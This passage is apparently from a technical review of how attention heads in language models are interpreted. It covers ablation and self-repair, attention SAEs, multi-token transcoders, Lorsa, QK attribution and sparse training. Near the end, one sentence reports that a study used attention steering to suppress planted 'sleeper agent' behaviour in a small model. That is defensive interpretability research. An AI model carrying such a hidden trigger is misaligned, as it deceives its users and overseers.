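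Nobody has shown that a real language model has a head with several roles and no superposition. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head is one. Its outputs form separate clusters, which the argument requires, but other heads may contribute to the same behaviours. Luger and colleagues propose finding weights for three new heads, each with one of the behaviours, and checking whether together they reproduce the original head's output. If that worked, researchers could separate such a head's roles by analysing that head alone, whereas separating a polysemantic neuron's meanings usually requires analysing its whole layer.

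It is also unclear whether polysemantic heads become more common as models grow. Kadem and Zheng write that they appear to. Hayes and colleagues suggest instead that heads in larger models have narrower roles, because their programs fitted those models' attention patterns better. But the better fit could also come from attention sinks, which were more common in the larger Llama models.

### When other components compensate

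Much of what we know about heads comes from removing them and seeing what the model can no longer do. This understates a head's role when other components make up for the loss, as the backup name movers described earlier do in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the right name's lead over the wrong one at 2.57. Removing the name movers changed that lead by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

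Removing heads one at a time is a poor way to find the backups, because a backup does little while the name movers are working. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of removing each one, a random backup ranked above a random other head only 60% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. When they ranked heads by how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed, the figure rose to 94%. It was only about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the method was picking out backups for the name movers in particular. But researchers must already know the main heads to use it.

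*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour in whole attention layers, where one layer compensates when another is missing. This happens even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might otherwise explain the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation when they removed single heads on ordinary training text. They define it as

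$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete, and for the same head it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes removing a head even raised the right token's score.

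Some of this self-repair happens without any other head or neuron reacting. Removing a head's output tends to make the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller number and enlarges the scores that remain. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of the self-repair. Small groups of neurons, which differ between prompts, account for some of the rest. The researchers thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

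Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. In their account, the compensating components don't wake up when something goes missing. They were already working against the component that was removed, and their opposition fades when its signal does. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is absent and −1 is reversed. A later component's contribution to the right answer is then approximately a straight line:

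$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

Suppose a component contributes 1 on its own and has a $\gamma$ of −3. It contributes −2 in the normal model and 1 when the signal is absent. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although it appears to compensate for the missing signal. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small behaves this way when the name movers are removed.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. They changed the signal in one or two neurons that carried more than half of each model's preference for the right answer, and measured 81 later units, including neurons and directions within heads. Of these, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of the slopes were negative. On the "Mary" task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The evidence is still narrow, because the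 main experiments use one type of question and the researchers chose units whose weights were linked to words such as "true" and "false".

Their results also show that compensation can occur when neurons are disturbed, not just heads. It has probably hindered research on heads more, because researchers often identify heads by ablation, while most neuron descriptions come from activations. But heads can also compensate by changing where they attend. To stop Haiku from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change the inputs to between 3% and 10% of its heads. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to change the inputs to fewer than half as many.

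Ablation is also less informative when a component has several roles. Kadem and Zheng point out that removing a polysemantic head disrupts all of its roles at once, so the result shows that the head matters but not what for. The same is true of a polysemantic neuron.

### How much of the gap is due to effort?

The usual pipeline for describing neurons needs a single number at each token. SAE features also have one, so researchers could use the same pipeline for them almost unchanged. For heads, they first had to decide what to describe.

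Feldhus and Kopf's survey shows how much these tools shaped the work. Ten of the studies it covers judge descriptions by the correlation between real and simulated activations, the most common measure. Only two describe heads, and one of those, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, still starts from a neuron. It finds a neuron that predicts a particular token, then prompts that activate the neuron, and then the heads responsible for activating it.

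These counts cover only descriptions in words, so they don't show that researchers neglected heads in general. Until about 2022, heads were better understood than neurons. If heads were simply harder by nature, neurons should have been better understood then too. The order changed because researchers found ways to describe neurons automatically and to replace them with learned features.

Anthropic's researchers then spent much effort trying to do the same for attention. The team had prioritized features spread across several heads, and a year later Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported on five approaches in *Progress on Attention*. They made progress on what information moves and between which positions, but described why models attend where they do as the "core remaining problem". Kamath and colleagues called attention a "major missing piece" in July 2025, months after the first attribution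 graphs had traced computation through MLP layers.

Jermyn and colleagues blame their first failure mainly on a training setup that they hadn't optimised well, which more work might fix. They also tried to rebuild attention patterns from simple rank-1 pieces, but they suspect that no reasonable number of such pieces can do it, which would make the difficulty a property of the heads themselves.

Another way to separate the two explanations is to use the same tools on heads as on neurons. Cho and colleagues did this with each head's strongest directions. Some of their descriptions scored well, but nobody has shown that together they explain a whole head. Better tools therefore seem to help explain the parts of a head more than the whole.

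### Where heads are easier

A model has far fewer heads than neurons, so one researcher could inspect every head in GPT-2 small, and covering a whole model automatically is cheap. Hayes and colleagues spent about 9 cents per head on their programs, or $150 for four models. The descriptions of the Llama neurons cost about half as much each, but more than $21,000 in total. (The programs cover only where a head attends, so a full account would cost more.)

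An attention pattern also links particular words, which gives a researcher an immediate starting point. Luger and colleagues spotted all three behaviours of the line-width head by seeing which tokens attended to which. This works best in early layers. In the middle layers, where the answer-selection and same-set suppression heads are, they found that the patterns usually gave only a vague idea of what a head was doing.

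Some heads can also be understood partly from their weights, because the QK and OV circuits are plain matrix products with no nonlinearity inside them. The concordance and discordance heads are an example. If a direction $u$ of length 1 is an eigenvector of $W_{QK}$, meaning that the matrix only rescales it, then

$$u^\top W_{QK}\, u = \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means that two positions sharing this direction attract each other's attention, and a negative one means that they repel it. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. The weights alone thus show that one set of heads looks for agreement and the other for disagreement, though not that they compare bananas with colours or check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, which the same heads also do.

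## Can attention layers be broken into simpler units, as MLP layers have been?

Attention layers have been only partly broken into simpler units. Researchers can now split an attention layer's output into thousands of features that have fairly simple descriptions. For a single pair of positions, they can also work out which features made a head attend from one to the other. But nobody has found units that explain both the output and where heads attend across ordinary text. For MLP layers, a transcoder has a simple rule for each feature's input and output, although it makes errors.

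### What such a unit would have to do

Each transcoder feature reads one direction of the residual stream and has a fixed effect when active. Luger and colleagues expect the counterpart for attention, which they call an attentional feature, to roughly resemble a small attention head with its own QK and OV circuits. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line-width head's three behaviours should correspond to three attentional features, and the answer-selection head perhaps to one.

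The model's own heads may fall short of this because one head can have several roles, as the line-width head does, or because one role may be spread over several heads. Researchers call the second case attention superposition. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes how it could arise with skip-trigrams, which are rules that predict a token from the current token and one earlier token, such as "keep … in" followed by "mind". If a model needs more of these rules for the same earlier token than it has heads, not every rule can have its own head. In a related two-head model, the first head promotes an answer and the second cancels it when the earlier token is the wrong one, so anyone who studied only the first head would misjudge when the model gives that answer.

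Anthropic's researchers first tried to find attentional features directly. Jermyn and colleagues trained a layer with many more heads than the original to produce the same outputs, and penalised each head by

$$\big[\,N(W_{QK})\,N(W_{OV})\,\big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

where $N$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The range of $\beta$ is what makes this penalty separate unrelated rules but keep a single complex behaviour together. Take $\beta = 0.75$ and two unrelated skip-trigrams, each with $N = 1$ in both circuits. One head holding both rules would have $N = 2$ in each circuit and a penalty of $4^{0.75}$, or 2.8, while two separate heads would cost 2 in total. Now take a head that uses one match ($N = 1$) to copy three kinds of information ($N = 3$). It costs $3^{0.75}$, or 2.3, while splitting it into three heads would cost 3.

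Some heads in the trained layer implemented single skip-trigrams or induction, but the results were messy. The researchers then tried simpler methods, each of which addressed part of the question.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

One of these methods is to train an SAE on the attention layer's output, as Kissane and colleagues did for their survey of GPT-2 small. The output is a sum over heads and positions, so researchers can divide a feature's activation in the same way. Leaving out the bias, an active feature with encoder direction $w$ has the activation

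$$f_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} w \cdot o^h_{ij}$$

where $o^h_{ij}$ is what head $h$ moves from position $j$ to position $i$. If a feature has an activation of 5, and 4 of that comes from one head at the word "Mary", the formula identifies the head and the word.

It doesn't explain why the head attended to "Mary", because each $o^h_{ij}$ already includes the attention weight. Jermyn and colleagues add that the same feature can draw on different heads in different prompts. They found these features broadly interpretable, including some for induction and succession. By adding the features to attribution graphs, they could see at which layer and position attention had acted. This was less useful than they had hoped, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from it.

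*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) changes the design for CLIP, a model that handles images, by training a transcoder with a separate encoder for each head. Each feature therefore has one known source, but a behaviour shared by several heads has to appear as several features.

### Multi-token transcoders

In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues described a replacement that also represents the movement of information. A multi-token transcoder works in three steps. An encoder computes the activation $f_k(j)$ of each feature $k$ at each source position $j$. The feature then moves to other positions along its own attention pattern, which is a fixed mixture of the patterns of the model's heads. Finally, a decoder writes the feature's direction $d_k$ at the destination. In symbols, apart from a constant, the output at position $i$ is

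$$\sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h c_{kh} A^h_{ij}\Big) f_k(j)$$

The numbers $c_{kh}$ are the feature's head loadings. Suppose a feature has loadings of 1 and 0.5 on two heads, which give "Mary" attention weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The feature's own weight on "Mary" is $1 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.7$. If its activation there is 4, its contribution at the destination is $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$.

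The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clean attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads and often had nearly identical loadings. A common but unexplained type of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which is possible because loadings can be negative.

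To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also looked worse and more often linked apparently unrelated tokens. In principle, the restricted version could not do better, because the unrestricted one can also set all but one loading to zero, so the evidence lies in the size of the gap. They called the result a "moderate update" towards superposition.

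They also asked whether what information moves is tied to where it moves. If the two were independent, ordinary SAE features passed through the model's heads should work as well as the multi-token features. The multi-token features looked somewhat cleaner. A version restricted to features trained as an ordinary SAE was harder to interpret and usually fitted the layer no better or substantially worse. This gives some support for studying the two circuits together.

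To look for representations shared between layers, the researchers also trained SAEs on the value vectors of layer 4, of layer 10, and of both together. For the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. They regard this as significant evidence of cross-layer representations. However, both layers read from the same residual stream, where information can persist from layer 4 to layer 10. A "Sally" feature present in both layers would count twice in the separate SAEs and once in the joint one, even if the heads in the two layers did unrelated things with it.

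### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the heads' attention patterns as well. Their method, Lorsa, trains thousands of small heads to reproduce an attention layer's output from its input. Each small head $h$ reads one direction $w_v^h$ and writes one direction $w_o^h$, so its OV circuit has rank 1:

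$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

At each position, only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ contribute. Because $z_i^h$ is a single number, researchers can apply the usual description pipeline to a Lorsa head. They can also split this number into contributions from each source position to see where the information came from.

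| In each layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits among the Lorsa heads | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active at each position | 64 | 128 |

Unlike the OV circuits, the QK circuits keep the original head dimension, and 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share each circuit. He et al. would have preferred small, independent QK circuits, but reducing the QK dimension below the original 64 in Pythia-160M made the reconstruction much worse, even with the same number of parameters.

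Many Lorsa heads look like narrower versions of known heads. One handles induction for the word "you", and others for surnames or abbreviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found a group that helps with arithmetic. On "36+62=", three of these heads move information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way. This explains how the model gets both numbers to the last position, but not how it adds them. The 2026 conference version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* also reports induction heads that work on characters within tokens.

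He and colleagues compared automatic descriptions of Lorsa heads with descriptions of attention-output SAE features in Pythia-160M. Lorsa scored higher in six of the 24 comparisons and lower in three, with no clear difference in the other 15. Half of the test passages were the strongest examples and half were random, much as in OpenAI's 2023 neuron test, so these scores also rarely reveal when a description is too broad.

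In a comparison of training setups, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. This rose only to 12.4% when the researchers fixed its QK circuits to those of the original heads, so learning new circuits evidently improves the reconstruction slightly. But with new circuits, a Lorsa head can attend to a position that the model's own heads ignore and still help to reproduce the output. An explanation of its attention then describes the replacement rather than the original layer. Transcoders have the same problem with MLP layers.

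Most Lorsa heads were also inactive, despite efforts by He and colleagues to tune the training. The team also failed to find pairs of Lorsa heads that work together across layers, as the two heads in induction do.

The three methods differ mainly in how they handle attention patterns:

| Method | Attention pattern | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Already applied by the model's heads | Why the heads attended there |
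| Multi-token transcoder | A fixed mixture of the heads' patterns | Why the heads attended there |
| Lorsa | New QK circuits, shared within groups | What the high-rank QK circuits respond to |

In all three, each feature writes along one direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this splits behaviours such as copying into many features, although one high-rank unit might describe them better. For example, a Lorsa layer needs separate heads for "you" and for surnames even if the model uses a single process for both. To find out how many directions a typical behaviour needs, Jermyn and colleagues grouped features with similar head loadings. They expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying, but found a smooth range of sizes, so there may be no natural number of directions per unit.

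### Finding out why a head attended

Attribution graphs originally did not explain attention, because Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed. In a graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, an arrow ran from the "B" token to the answer "B". The arrow correctly traced the information but did not show how the model had picked B over A and C, which was the interesting question.

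In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues added the missing explanation with QK attribution, their name for the expansion into feature pairs described earlier. In full, each position's vector also includes a constant $c$ and an error $\varepsilon$:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a u_a + c + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_b g_b u_b + c + \varepsilon_j$$

The attention score, before scaling, is then

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a g_b\, u_a^\top W_{QK} u_b + \sum_b g_b\, c^\top W_{QK} u_b + \sum_a f_a\, u_a^\top W_{QK} c + c^\top W_{QK} c + \text{error terms}$$

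The first sum contains the feature pairs. The second gives how much a feature at the key position adds to the head's attention score, whatever the current position contains. The third sum and the term with two constants each add the same amount to the score of every key position, so they cancel in the softmax. The expression is exact as long as it includes the error terms.

Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. In a transcoder graph, an arrow can cross many layers, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially. With 32 heads in each layer and the option of bypassing them all, three layers already offer $33^3$, or 35,937, routes through attention alone. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions of the source and target features and $a_s$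 and $a_t$ their activations, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s a_t\,(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h v_s)\,A^h_{ij}$$

to the arrow from position $j$ to position $i$. This choice has a cost. The steps through MLP layers are no longer linear, as they were in the transcoder graphs, so an explanation may hold only for the particular prompt.

### The multiple-choice question, step by step

As described earlier, the "correct answer" feature at "1945" attracts attention by matching a feature that indicates the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers hypothesized that an earlier head had already copied the label "B" to that position. QK attribution showed that the "correct answer" feature also interacts with the constant on the query side. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model has to choose an option.

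With invented numbers, the scores after scaling might look like this:

| | (A) 1776 | (B) 1945 | (C) 1865 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant with "correct answer" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "About to answer" with "correct answer" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All other terms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total score | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If this account is right, moving the "correct answer" feature to another option should move the attention and change the answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering, or artificially raising or lowering a feature. They lowered the "correct answer" features on option B, and in two other versions they also raised them on option A or option C. They changed only the input to the heads' keys. They report that the experiments validated the mechanism. In the invented example, moving the feature from B to C would give C a weight of 0.99.

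The explanation leaves out the most interesting part, how the model knows that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" feature seems to combine information about 1945 with information from the question about the end of World War II, but error terms hide the details.

QK attribution also helped explain a case that earlier graphs had not fully explained. Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", and the graph contained an arrow from "small" to "large". The researchers had guessed that some heads reverse meanings, but couldn't explain what activated those heads. Using QK attribution, they found that "opposite" features at the current position play a large part in activating them. When they suppressed these features, the model began to predict "petit" or French words with similar meanings.

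The method still leaves out the competition between positions. If option C in the table had a score of 5, the weight on B would fall from 0.99 to 0.73, even though the terms in B's list would not change.

Since then, researchers have combined QK attribution with learned attention units. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced a public tool for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. It uses what the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University calls complete replacement models, which have transcoder features in place of the MLP layers and Lorsa heads in place of the attention layers. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the tool lists the features and feature pairs that contributed most to a Lorsa head's attention. This is the closest thing so far to an attribution graph that covers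 both kinds of layer, although it explains the replacement's attention rather than the original heads'.

Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues, in *Feature-Resolved Attention*, also split attention into contributions from features and used the result for steering. They report that in a small TinyStories model they completely suppressed "sleeper agent" behaviour, which a model is trained to hide until a trigger appears. This is good evidence that the contributions affect behaviour, but a planted behaviour in a small model is probably easier to isolate than most of what heads do.

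### Can a few directions explain where a head attends?

QK attribution can produce thousands of terms for one score. Jermyn and colleagues had tried to avoid this with a method they call QK diagonalization. It trains one encoder on a head's queries and another on its keys, and allows each query feature to interact only with its own partner:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_k p_k(i)\, r_k(j)$$

If 50 partnered features were active at both positions, there would be 50 terms to read instead of 2,500. The researchers trained the encoders so that the resulting scores, after the softmax, reproduced the head's attention pattern.

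The researchers couldn't find a setup that was both accurate and sparse. In almost every version, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the output. The others were inactive or cancelled each other out, and adding more features didn't reduce the error. The induction features were often interpretable, and some went beyond repeated words to cover, for example, surnames or syllables in words starting with C or K. Induction may suit this format because it is easy to divide into separate matches, one for each thing that repeats. The researchers then began trying features with several dimensions. Lorsa lost accuracy when He and colleagues reduced its QK dimension, which also suggests that such features are needed.

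Work on singular vectors has produced a more encouraging result. Like Cho and colleagues' descriptions of heads, it splits $W_{QK}$ into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked why these directions should correspond to anything the model represents.

They trained a toy model in which they knew all the features. Its head had to attend whenever feature $w_0$ was present at the query position and $w_1$ at the key position. After training, $W_{QK}$ had one large singular value, and its two directions lined up with $w_0$ and $w_1$. Roughly, the head needs $w_0^\top W_{QK} w_1$ to be large and the same product with any other feature to be small, which pulls $W_{QK} w_1$ towards $w_0$. Franco and colleagues proved that the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly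 in all directions. If they aren't, the solution is

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} w_0, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} w_1$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how unevenly the query and key features are spread. When they made the features almost as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75. The alignment also held for 20 pairs of features at once. When a head had more pairs to match than it had dimensions, some of the features shared directions.

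In a real model, nobody knows the true features in advance, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theory. If a head attends because of a few features, and its singular vectors match them, then a few singular vectors should account for the attention. They measured this using the lead of one position's score over the average of the other $m - 1$:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{n \ne j} s_{in}$$

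This includes some of the competition that QK attribution leaves out, though only as an average. For the heads in Pythia-160M that take part in the "Mary" task, one to four singular vectors were typically enough. The concentration on a few directions developed during training and disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the directions, so it wasn't due only to the sizes of the singular values.

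The count of one to four may be too low. It is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum is at least the lead, so it can leave out large terms that cancel each other. If the terms are 5, 3, −4 and −2, the lead is 2 and the count is 1, although all four terms are substantial. The test also covers heads already known to matter for one task.

This result is still compatible with the failure of QK diagonalization. A head may use only a few directions to attend to one name but use different ones on other text, so a full account of the head would need many. Franco and colleagues also found that the largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. Cho and colleagues described only each head's three strongest directions, so they may have missed the ones that mattered most in a given sentence.

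### Do real models have attention superposition?

Anthropic's two statements on attention superposition seem to conflict. In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence" of it. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that some attentional features are spread across heads but wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Jermyn, Luger and Joshua Batson co-wrote both.

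Both statements can be true because they concern different kinds of evidence. The 2025 evidence is statistical and covers a whole layer, where features that can use several heads reconstruct the output with fewer active features than those limited to one. Luger and colleagues are asking for a specific case of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when one looks at several together.

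Heads that do similar jobs could produce the first kind of evidence without providing an example of the second. For instance, He and colleagues trace the Lorsa head for "you" in almost equal parts to two heads in Pythia-160M, so it counts as spread across heads. But both are induction heads, and a researcher could recognise the behaviour in either one. Luger and colleagues reject the heads that track line width as an example for the same reason. Those heads carry out a complex calculation together, but each is interpretable by itself.

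It is also uncertain how many Lorsa heads are spread across several original heads. He et al. counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M. About half of the Lorsa heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. That would mean about half are spread, but the paper's main text says about 25%, perhaps because it includes only those spread over at least three heads. Both figures also depend on Lorsa having found the right units.

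The evidence is therefore fairly good that several heads often contribute to the same output. It is much weaker for the stronger claim that models spread behaviours across heads so that each head is misleading when studied alone. Toy models show that this can happen, but Luger and colleagues doubt whether the existing ones capture what real heads do. Franco and colleagues still list coordinated use of directions across heads as an open question. If such behaviours are rare, researchers could make much more progress by splitting one head at a time.

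### Training models to have simpler attention

Another approach is to change the model so that it is easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models in which most weights are zero. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

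We can't yet learn much about attention in particular from these results. Lin and colleagues released a public viewer for one of the models, with a warning that the work wasn't fully validated, and it covers only MLP layers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists unstable training and difficulty with scaling as the main drawbacks of weight sparsity.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training GPT-2 so that its attention layers use fewer connections between positions. The researchers built attribution graphs for the original and sparse versions and counted the heads and pairs of positions needed to account for 90% of an arrow's strength. On average, the sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs. In one case, it needed five heads, while the original needed more than 40.

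That makes the search for the relevant heads and positions much shorter, and it reduces the competition between positions that QK attribution handles badly. But the further training may have changed how the model does a task, so the simpler circuit isn't necessarily a simplified version of the original. The number of heads fell much less than the number of connections, and each remaining head may still have several roles.
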